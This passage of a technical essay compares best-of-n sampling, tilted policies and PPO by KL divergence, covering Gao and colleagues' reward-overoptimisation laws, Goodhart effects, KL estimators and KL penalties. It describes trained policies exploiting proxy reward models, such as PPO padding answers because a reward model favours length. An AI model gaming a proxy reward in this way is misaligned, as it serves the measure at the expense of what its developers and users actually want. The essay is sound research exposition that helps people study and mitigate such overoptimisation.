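The drift can also be spread over many features, so that a reader might not notice any one of the changes. If a hundred independent features each move by 0.3 standard deviations, the divergence totals 4.5 nats.

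The same division is possible without Gaussian features. The total divergence always equals the divergence between the two distributions of rewards plus the average divergence among responses with the same reward. Only the first term can change the average reward. The second term is zero for the tilted policy, because its density ratio depends only on the reward, so responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. The same is true of best-of-n if it breaks ties at random. If long answers tend to get high rewards, both methods will lengthen the answers, but neither will change anything unrelated to the reward.

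A trained policy has no such guarantee. An update that raises the probability of one high-scoring response also changes the probabilities of many others, because the same weights produce them all. The penalty discourages divergence that adds no reward, but only a perfect optimiser would eliminate it.

### When best-of-n comes close to the optimum

The Gaussian comparison depends on one assumption about rewards. Several papers prove that best-of-n is close to the tilted policy under other assumptions, though they use different definitions of closeness.

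Yang and colleagues study long responses in a simplified language model that draws every token independently from the same distribution. The reward of a response is the sum of fixed scores for its tokens. For a response of $m$ tokens and a budget of $\delta$ nats per token, they set $n = e^{m\delta}$, so that best-of-n and the tilted policy each have a divergence of at most $m\delta$. As responses get longer, the mix of tokens under best-of-n approaches the mix under the tilted policy, so their rewards per token converge. The closeness result from the start of this section then implies that the divergence between the two policies, divided by $m$, tends to zero.

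Dividing by the length $m$ weakens the conclusion, because the total divergence between the policies can still grow if it grows more slowly than $m$. The required $n$ is also enormous for realistic texts. Even 100 tokens at 0.1 nats each require about 22,000 samples. The theorem describes typical responses, and Yang and colleagues only conjecture that the probabilities of unusual rewards also match.

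Their numerical checks are more encouraging for ordinary values of n. With randomly chosen base policies and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy with the same divergence for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the distance stayed below 0.5 nats.

Mroueh gives a bound for finite n without the assumptions about tokens. If rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$ and $n = e^K$, the divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy is at most

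$$\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,B\,\big(e^{2B/\beta}-1\big)}{\beta}\,e^{-K/2}.$$

As the budget $K$ grows, the last factor shrinks, but $\beta$ shrinks too, so $e^{2B/\beta}$ grows at least as fast as $e^K$ and more than cancels the improvement. When n is 3 or more, the bound exceeds $2B/\beta$ nats, a limit that follows directly from Yang and colleagues' closeness result because two average rewards between $-B$ and $B$ cannot differ by more than $2B$. The bound is therefore too loose to show that the two policies are close at any practical n.

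We can get a much sharper result by measuring success as the win rate against the base policy. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, argue for this measure because preference data show only which response is better. Any order-preserving transformation of the reward fits such data equally well but changes the average reward.

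A response's chance of beating a random draw from the base policy is its rank $u$. Maximising the win rate at a fixed divergence is therefore the same problem as before with the rank in place of the reward, and the solution is a tilted policy that multiplies base probabilities by $e^{cu}$ for some constant $c$. Assuming that rewards are continuous, so that ties and repeats don't occur, Gui and colleagues calculate both its win rate and its divergence:

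$$\text{win rate} = \frac{(c-1)e^c+1}{c\,(e^c-1)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{(c-1)e^c+1}{e^c-1} - \log\frac{e^c-1}{c}.$$

The win rates of best-of-n and the optimal policy with the same divergence differ most at n = 2, where they are 66.7% and 67.6% respectively. At equal win rates, the formulas give best-of-n a KL divergence at most about 0.023 nats higher than the optimal policy's, with the largest difference at n = 3. Gui and colleagues nevertheless doubt that KL captures unwanted changes in behaviour, partly because response length varied widely in their experiments in ways that the estimated KL did not reflect.

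Best-of-Poisson removes most of even this small excess. Khalaf and colleagues replace the fixed number of samples by a random one: they draw a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, add one so that there is always at least one response, and then run best-of-n as usual. Best-of-n with $k+1$ samples has the density $(k+1)u^k$ over ranks, and averaging this over the Poisson distribution gives

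$$(\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

Apart from the slowly varying factor $\mu u + 1$, this is exponential in the rank, as the optimum is. Khalaf and colleagues assume that rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so that reward and rank are equal. They calculate that the divergence of Best-of-Poisson is then at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted policy with the same average reward.

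### Ranks and reward values

The results for ranks do not carry over to every reward, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. If a reward model doubled the gap between its highest-scoring response and the rest, best-of-n would select the same responses, but the tilted policy would give the highest-scoring response more probability.

An example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows how far best-of-n can fall short of the optimum. The base policy has three responses with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, so most of the possible gain comes from the rare third response. Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.42 nats and raises the average reward from 0.09 to 0.24, but the tilted policy with the same divergence reaches 0.32. Best-of-4 raises the second response to a probability of 0.50 and the third to only 0.19, while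 the tilted policy leaves the second at about 0.20 and raises the third to 0.34. In this example, best-of-n comes close to the optimum only at about n = 50.

The exponential distribution of rewards is an intermediate case. Best-of-11 raises the mean reward by two standard deviations at a divergence of 1.49 nats, while the tilted policy achieves the same gain at 0.91 nats. Best-of-n compares worse with the tilted policy in nats as more of the possible reward lies in rare responses with very high scores.

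Soft best-of-n avoids this problem by using the reward values. It draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. A very small $\beta$ makes it almost always choose the highest score, which is ordinary best-of-n. If instead $\beta$ stays fixed and n grows, its output approaches the tilted policy for that $\beta$, as Jiao and colleagues also prove for bounded rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an explicit rate, writing $\pi_{n,\beta}$ for the soft best-of-n policy:

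$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{n,\beta}) \le \frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right).$$

The number of samples this takes depends on how strongly the policy is weighted towards high rewards. For a distance of at most 0.01 nats, the bound requires 28 samples at $\beta = 1$, 139 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 550,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A developer can therefore reproduce the ideal result of gentle reinforcement learning by sampling without any training, but strong optimisation soon requires too many samples to be practical.

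### Budgets averaged over prompts

All these comparisons concern a single prompt. The tilted policy has another advantage across many prompts, because a training run normally uses the same $\beta$ for every prompt and lets the divergence vary. With Gaussian rewards, the divergence on a prompt whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats, so the policy moves furthest where the answers differ most in reward. Best-of-n has the same divergence on every prompt, except when answers tie or repeat.

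Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half. A policy that uses the optimal tilt with 2 nats on every prompt gains 4 points of reward on average. Tilting with a single $\beta$ can achieve the same gain with an average of 1.6 nats, using 0.32 on each prompt in the first half and 2.88 on each prompt in the second. Part of any difference between published curves may therefore come from how each method distributes its divergence over prompts.

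### An experiment with ideal reinforcement learning

Aouad and colleagues compare best-of-n with tilting on text from a real model. Their theory adds a second limit on the gold reward, which comes from the amount of preference data. They treat the rewards of different responses as independent Gaussian variables, so that comparisons provide no information about responses that do not appear in them. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, of which a fraction $p$ is relevant to any given prompt. A policy can then do no better than choose the best of those, and the gain in gold reward is at most

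$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further divergence cannot raise this ceiling. More data can raise it, but slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter chat model and paired them into up to 300,000 comparisons, which the gold model labelled. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, selected among them with the proxies, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy could achieve at any strength of optimisation.

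With the smallest proxy, this peak was nearly linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for best-of-n and 0.991 for tilting. A line in $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse, at about 0.80 for both. The data hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, which reached 0.990 and 0.988 and fitted slightly better when noise had changed a third of the labels. For the two larger proxies without noise, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. The pattern appeared even though the gold scores were not quite Gaussian. On all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined in detail, the distribution had a longer tail at low scores than at high ones.

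Aouad and colleagues used the tilting arm to represent reinforcement learning, but they did not train a policy. They reweighted the 8,192 existing responses by the exponential of their proxy scores and calculated the resulting average, which makes this arm a form of soft best-of-n with a very large n. Apart from chance differences in the sample, such a policy cannot drift in ways that don't affect the proxy score. Its divergence from the uniform distribution over the pool also cannot exceed $\log 8192$, or 9.0 nats. The fits relate the peak reward to the amount of preference data. They support the idea that the two ideal methods benefit from data in the same way, but they do not test whether both methods give the same reward at a given divergence, and they do not cover PPO.

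No method can gain more reward than the tilted policy at the same divergence. With Gaussian rewards, best-of-n needs at most about a fifth more divergence than the tilted policy to gain the same reward, and the difference almost disappears when success is measured by win rate. Rewards concentrated in rare responses can widen the gap. Perfect reinforcement learning would produce the tilted policy, so it would never need more divergence than best-of-n for the same proxy gain. PPO needed far more in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, so the excess must come from how the policies were trained.

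## One reward model optimised by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues wanted to track the gold reward well past the point where further optimisation starts to lower it, with enough measurements to fit a curve. Collecting that many human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead of people.

### The experiment

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues treated its scores as the truth. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, and always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Each proxy approximated the gold model imperfectly, and they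 could score any response with both.

For most experiments the base policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The prompts covered a broad range of written instructions. Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one.

They ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000. To avoid drawing fresh samples for every value of n, they scored one large pool of responses, then averaged the gold score of the response with the highest proxy score over every possible subset of size n. Sorting the pool by proxy score makes it easy to count how many subsets each response wins. In a pool of four with n = 2, for example, there are six pairs, and the responses win 0, 1, 2 and 3 of them, from the lowest-scoring to the highest. They calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n with the usual formula.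 For reinforcement learning, they used PPO with mostly default settings and no KL penalty, except in one set of runs that had a penalty.

One example in the paper's appendix is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with answers selected by a proxy of only 12 million parameters. A single draw produced a muddled passage about mussels, with a gold score of −0.52. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which scored 0.48. At n = 100 the selected answer was a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The proxy score only rises with n, while the gold score rises, falls and rises again. The gold score follows a regular pattern only when averaged over many questions.

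### Two laws for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and fitted a different curve to each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

$R$ is the average gold reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are coefficients that depend on the proxy. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty.)

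They found both forms by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and only then extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (10 nats), where the form still predicted the gold scores well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the low-KL part of each run and compared its extrapolation with the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen such data when they chose the form.

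Gao and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning law also fails near the base policy, because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero. An infinite slope is impossible for Gaussian gold scores under the square-root limit. They tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which keeps the slope finite, but the modified law extrapolated much worse.

The peak of each curve is where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, and for reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$. This gives:

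| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak ($d$) | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| KL at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta^2$ | $e^{2\alpha/\beta-2}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| KL at which the gain is all lost | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

The caption to the paper's chart of the highest best-of-n scores gives the formula $\alpha/2\beta$, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.

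Gao and colleagues show the coefficients and peaks only in charts, without stating the KL at each peak. In *Lecture 9* of his course, Lambert reads the charts as showing about ten times as much KL for reinforcement learning as for best-of-n. The peak also depends on the task and the reward model. In its April 2022 post, six months before the paper, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning typically reached a KL of around 10 nats in settings such as summarisation before the true objective began to fall.

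As an invented example, suppose that best-of-n has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and reinforcement learning has $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\beta = 0.158$. Gold reward then peaks at 1.0 for both methods, at 4 nats for best-of-n and 40 nats for reinforcement learning.

| KL (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
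| 16 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| 40 | out of reach | 1.00 |
| 100 | out of reach | 0.86 |

At 10 nats, best-of-n has lost a third of its gain, while reinforcement learning is still improving, so the figure in nats is not enough to decide which policy to stop optimising. There is little to compare beyond 10 nats, because best-of-n would need about $6\times10^{17}$ samples per prompt to reach 40 nats.

No fixed exchange rate can make nats of reinforcement learning comparable to nats of best-of-n, because the two laws have different shapes. In the example, one nat of best-of-n is equivalent to ten nats of reinforcement learning at the peaks, but to almost nineteen where the gold reward has fallen back to its starting value. The last row of the table of peaks shows that this 1.85-fold increase in the rate doesn't depend on the invented numbers.

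### What the coefficients stand for

Gao and colleagues interpret $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as two kinds of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Both kinds come from a 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

Regressional Goodhart arises when the proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for lucky noise. If both parts are Gaussian and independent, each point of proxy reward brings a fixed fraction of a point of gold reward:

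$$\frac{\text{variance of the gold reward}}{\text{variance of the gold reward} + \text{variance of the noise}}.$$

With equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy reward is a gain in the gold reward. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. The proxy rises roughly linearly with $d$ for both methods, so Gao and colleagues treat the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

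Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy fails on responses unlike those in its training data. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think this accounts for most of $\beta$, the coefficient that eventually bends the curve downwards. A commenter on their post doubted that the effects separate so cleanly. The authors replied that pure noise of the kind they analyse can be separated cleanly, but agreed that the boundaries between the other effects are unclear.

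Larger proxies had better coefficients. For best-of-n, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, and $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. Because $\beta$ is in an exponent in the formula for the reinforcement learning peak, a small reduction in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way. Lowering the invented $\beta$ from 0.158 to 0.14 moves it from 40 nats to 84. The same proportional change for best-of-n would move its peak from 4 nats to about 5.

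The reinforcement learning law also implies that the same total distance can lead to different gold rewards, depending on how often the reward model is retrained. Suppose developers divide a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh data before each one. If every stage follows the same law and the distances add up, the final gold reward is higher by $\beta d\log k$ than with a single reward model. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it.

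### How the two methods compared

KL worked well as a measure of optimisation pressure within each method. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, the larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also far more before the gold reward fell. Equal KL therefore did not mean equal proxy gain or equal loss of gold reward across these two methods. The experiment did not measure unrelated behaviour or rare bad outputs.

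In the PPO runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps about quadrupled it. Doubling n in best-of-n sampling instead adds a fixed amount to the KL.

The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, one possible alternative to KL for measuring optimisation. Early on, though, reinforcement learning needed a bigger rise in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n. Later it reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n, despite its much larger KL.

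### Whether local search explains the difference

Gao and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that best-of-n searches very locally around the base policy, so its KL grows only with $\log n$, while each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy the previous step produced, so the changes build up.

This describes correctly how KL grows with samples and with training steps. But the puzzle is why each nat brings less reward, and the growth rates don't settle that. Consider an ideal learner that multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{\eta r}$ at each step, where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\eta$ a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. After $t$ steps it has multiplied the base probabilities by $e^{t\eta r}$, which makes it a tilted policy. If rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, its divergence is

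$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{t^2\eta^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The ideal learner starts each step from its previous policy, and its KL grows with the square of the step count, as it did in the PPO runs. Yet no policy can get more proxy reward at the same KL, so building on earlier steps does not in itself reduce the proxy reward a learner can reach at a given KL. Yang and colleagues argue that best-of-n does well on charts of reward against KL because it comes close to this same optimum.

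A better explanation is the irrelevant drift that Gao and colleagues describe in their warning. Lambert's factor of ten gives a rough estimate of its size. If PPO needs 30 nats for a gain in proxy reward that best-of-n achieves with 3, and if the rewards are Gaussian, the tilted policy would need only about 2.6. Around nine tenths of PPO's divergence would then contribute nothing to the proxy reward. The true share could be quite different, because Lambert's factor comes from reading two charts and Gao and colleagues did not separate the useful part of the divergence from the rest.

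Some of the excess may come from a loss of variety. Settling on one of a thousand equally likely and equally good wordings, for example, uses 6.9 nats. In the comments on their post, the authors mention that the entropy of the output, a measure of its variety, typically falls roughly linearly over training.

KL grew with the square of the number of steps, which also suggests that training kept pushing in much the same directions, including those that did not affect the reward. If the excess KL came from random steps, each in a new direction, KL would grow in proportion to the number of steps.

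### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained with KL penalties of different strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalised runs reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL, as expected if the penalty removed some of the useless drift.

The penalty did not improve the gold reward, which followed the same curve against KL whatever the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on that curve. Gao and colleagues concluded that the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. The penalised policies also had a larger gap between proxy and gold rewards, which is why all the other runs used no penalty.

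A commenter on the post noticed that penalised and early-stopped policies have different proxy scores at equal KL, so they must be different policies even though they get the same gold score. The authors had no firm explanation, but guessed that penalised runs take many more steps to reach a given KL and that the extra steps "do something weird". They had not measured how far apart the two kinds of policy were.

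Gao and colleagues were less sure of this result than of the others. They had seen different behaviour with other hyperparameters (settings of the training run, such as the learning rate), but the same pattern in other environments. PPO also complicates the result because it limits how far each update may move from a recent version of the policy, which indirectly slows the drift from the base policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

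### How far the result reaches

The comparison comes from one set of instruction prompts, models of the GPT-3 generation and one reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, with mostly default settings. Better-tuned PPO might have used less KL. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results in WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web, but did not publish a second full set of curves. The difference between the methods is large, but its exact size may well be specific to these runs.

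Another limitation is that the gold model came from the same family as the proxies and was itself trained on human preferences, so it probably made some of the same mistakes. The version published in 2023 adds that a synthetic gold reward can give only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The 2022 version stated that some changes raise KL without raising either reward, but the 2023 version says only that such changes "may exist".

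### Later comparisons

A year later, Coste and colleagues published the closest replication, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using open models. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion and was trained on human preferences. They ran best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats, and PPO for 3,000 steps. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

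They found that the gold reward rose and then fell in the same way under both methods. For best-of-n, they had trouble seeing the fall without noisy labels, because drawing and scoring enough samples would have taken too much compute. Scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts had already taken about 700 GPU-hours.

Their PPO charts extend to a KL of 150, which looks like a confirmation that reinforcement learning uses much more. But they did not estimate KL as the average log ratio. To reduce the variance and avoid negative values, they averaged half the square of the log ratio:

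$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

This estimate is close to the KL divergence when the two policies are similar, but far too high otherwise. For a Gaussian reward and a tilted policy with a true divergence of $K$ nats, the log ratio has mean $K$ and variance $2K$, so the estimate is $K + K^2/2$. A true divergence of 1 nat becomes 1.5, and 10 nats become 60. For any policy, the average of a square is at least the square of the average, so an estimate of 150 means a true divergence of at most $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17 nats.

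That holds if Coste and colleagues applied the formula to whole responses, as they write it. If their code applied it to each token and summed the results, the error would be much smaller, since the log ratio of a single token is usually small. They do not specify which they did, so their PPO runs may have gone about eighteen times as far as their best-of-n runs, or only twice as far. They do note that the two KL scales differ, partly because of how KL is calculated. Gao and colleagues give their formula for best-of-n but do not describe their estimator for PPO, so the original factor of ten is uncertain for the same reason.

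The sample answers differ in a way that doesn't depend on the estimator. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO against a single reward model named the right one, then repeatedly said that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines. Best-of-n with a single reward model answered in one sentence, though it mentioned an irrelevant flight from San Francisco. Coste and colleagues conclude that the reward model had learned to favour long answers regardless of content. The extra length also adds to PPO's total divergence.

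Their paper mainly tested a remedy, which was to train five reward models and either use the lowest of their scores or reduce the score when the models disagreed. Either method eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n. PPO still overoptimised somewhat unless they added a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimisation took a penalty of 0.2 and considerably reduced the final gold reward. The KL penalty therefore made a practical difference here, but mainly in combination with a better proxy.

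*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) tests part of the comparison by training small models to combine N given numbers to reach a target K. A program can check the answers, so no gold model is needed. PPO improved steadily when it used the true reward. Against a learned reward model, it improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. A strong KL penalty held back learning, and a weak one did not prevent the fall. These results support the basic pattern, but the PPO results include no KL comparison with best-of-n.

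*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm on summarisation and dialogue. It varies the KL penalty to measure the reward each algorithm achieves at each KL divergence, and the two curves are nearly the same. If that holds more widely, the inefficiency that Gao and colleagues saw is not specific to PPO and may be common to methods that train a model's weights. The study scored policies with a reward model and did not test best-of-n, so it can't show how far either algorithm was from the optimum.

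The same reward model can also suit one method better than the other. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but that reinforcement learning can do worse with it than with a less accurate one. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while the speed of reinforcement learning depends on how far apart they are. Training is therefore slow when a reward model ranks responses perfectly but gives the likely ones almost equal scores. So using one proxy for both methods, as Gao and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee a neutral comparison.

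We found no full repeat of the 2022 design with models from 2025 or 2026. *APLOT* (2025) is the closest. It samples answers to 300 prompts from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, selects among them with proxy reward models, and scores the selected answers with a gold model of 27 billion parameters. It also trains policies with PPO, but as a separate test of its reward model, and does not compare them with best-of-n on a shared KL axis. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) applies the synthetic gold reward approach to methods that learn directly from preferences. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* cites earlier findings that best-of-n often beats KL-regularised reinforcement learning on win rate at a given KL, but its own contribution is theoretical. A new comparison would need the same proxy, gold model and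 KL estimator for both methods, and would ideally report how much of the divergence changes the proxy score.

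## Fine-tuning, preference training and prompt changes on the same axis

A formula gives the divergence of best-of-n before sampling, but no similar formula exists for fine-tuning, preference training or prompt changes. Developers have to measure the divergence for these methods, and two teams can get different results for the same model.

### Estimating KL from samples

The usual estimate is the average log ratio over sampled responses. Lambert computes it in a few lines of code in *Lecture 10* of his course. The code adds up each model's log-probabilities for the tokens in a response, then subtracts the base model's total from the optimised model's.

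This estimate is right on average, but the log ratio varies widely between responses. For a Gaussian reward and a tilted policy with a divergence of $K$ nats, the log ratio has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2K}$. At 10 nats the standard deviation is 4.5, so the average over 256 responses has a standard error of about 0.3 nats, which is good enough for most purposes. At 0.01 nats the standard deviation is 0.14, fourteen times the divergence, and reducing the standard error to 10% of the divergence would take about 20,000 samples.

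Divergences this small are common in code that works token by token. Lambert mentions three estimators from a 2020 note by John Schulman. If $\rho$ is the density ratio of a sampled token or response, they are

$$k_1=\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\log\rho+\frac1\rho-1.$$

The first is the ordinary log ratio, and $k_2$ is the half-square that Coste and colleagues used. The correction in $k_3$, $1/\rho-1$, averages zero over samples from the optimised policy. It is high when $\log\rho$ is low, so for small divergences most of the noise cancels. In the Gaussian case, a single sample has the following mean and standard deviation:

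| True KL (nats) | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.14 | 0.01 ± 0.014 | 0.01 ± 0.014 |
| 1 | 1 ± 1.4 | 1.5 ± 2.0 | 1 ± 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 ± 4.5 | 60 ± 47 | 10 ± 22,000 |

For single tokens, $k_3$ reduces the noise tenfold and adds no bias. For whole responses at 10 nats, it is unreliable. Its average is correct only because of extremely rare responses with a tiny density ratio, which a sample of a thousand will usually miss. The estimate would then be about 9 nats, with no sign of the error.

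The code can also avoid part of the noise by computing the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position and adding these values up along the response. This is possible because the vocabulary is finite. The only remaining randomness is in which text is sampled. This method takes more memory because the code needs the probability of every possible token, not just the sampled one.

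The divergence also depends on the sampling settings. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. In the sleep example, if we treat each answer as a single token, policy P's divergence from the base policy is 0.33 nats at temperature 1 and 0.64 nats when both policies are at temperature 0.7. An experimenter who samples at 0.7 but scores the samples with the unadjusted probabilities, which is an easy mistake, gets 0.43 nats, which is not the divergence at either temperature.

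Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained models to write summaries of at most 53 tokens. During training the models sampled at temperature 0.7, but the quality comparisons used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The divergence in the training logs therefore applies to a somewhat different policy from the one the judge evaluated. It also leaves out anything the models would have written after token 53.

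### What 10 nats can mean

Even if two papers report a divergence of 10 for the same kind of model, with the same estimator, temperature and prompts, their models may be very different distances from the original base policy.

The easiest difference to spot is whether a paper reports totals or values per token. A reader can convert between the two if the paper gives the average length.

A moving reference model is harder to correct for. Suppose developers train in five stages and replace the reference model with the current policy after each one. Each stage moves the policy 10 nats from its own reference, so the logged divergence never exceeds 10, however far the final policy is from the original base. For Gaussian features, the divergence is half the squared shift. If every stage pushes in the same direction, the shifts add up, and the final policy is $5^2\times10=250$ nats from the original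 base. If the stages push in unrelated directions, the total is 50 nats. If the last stage undid the others, the total could fall back towards zero.

Some methods limit only the size of each update. A hundred updates of 0.001 nats each can move the policy 10 nats from the base if they all point the same way, but only 0.1 nats if each goes in a new direction. The total distance therefore can't be calculated from the per-update limit without knowing the directions of the updates.

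### From KL controllers to no penalty

Ziegler and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by holding some of their runs near a target divergence from one fixed base. Lambert gives the rule they used to adjust the penalty strength $\beta$ after each update:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta\,(1+0.1\,e),\qquad e=\frac{K}{K^*}-1.$$

$K$ is the measured divergence and $K^*$ is the target. The rule clips the relative error $e$ to between −0.2 and 0.2, so $\beta$ changes by at most 2% per update. If the divergence stays at least 20% above the target, $\beta$ doubles in 35 updates. An early variant of PPO doubled or halved $\beta$ in a single step. Both controllers hold an estimate of the divergence near the target, so runs with the same target are comparable only if they also use the same estimator and sampling settings.

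Such controllers have become rare. Lambert notes that TRL, a library for training language models, has deleted its version, while the open-instruct code now uses a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05. Many recipes for training reasoning models have no penalty. GLM-5's recipe drops it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward for TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, and they set $\beta$ to zero.

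According to Lambert, these newer runs usually fail because two copies of the current model drift apart. One piece of software generates the text and another trains on it, often with slightly different weights or numerical rounding. In TMax, the resulting instability was absent in interactions of fewer than five turns and grew beyond ten. Several 2026 methods therefore skip training on tokens where the two copies' probabilities differ too much. One of them, DPPO, measures the difference by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. These checks don't limit how far the model moves from the base policy.

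Lambert also argues that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to overoptimisation than learned reward models, and so have less need of a KL penalty. That may be true of the training he describes, but it isn't a reason to stop recording the divergence. He shows a public training run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with no KL penalty ($\beta=0$), in which the reward climbs over about a million episodes while the logged KL rises and then fluctuates. Developers can still place such a run on the KL axis if they keep the base model and score the samples with it.

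### Preference methods at matched divergence

The main comparisons of preference training at equal KL date from 2024. They concern methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the tilted policy, for which the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the method therefore minimises

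$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

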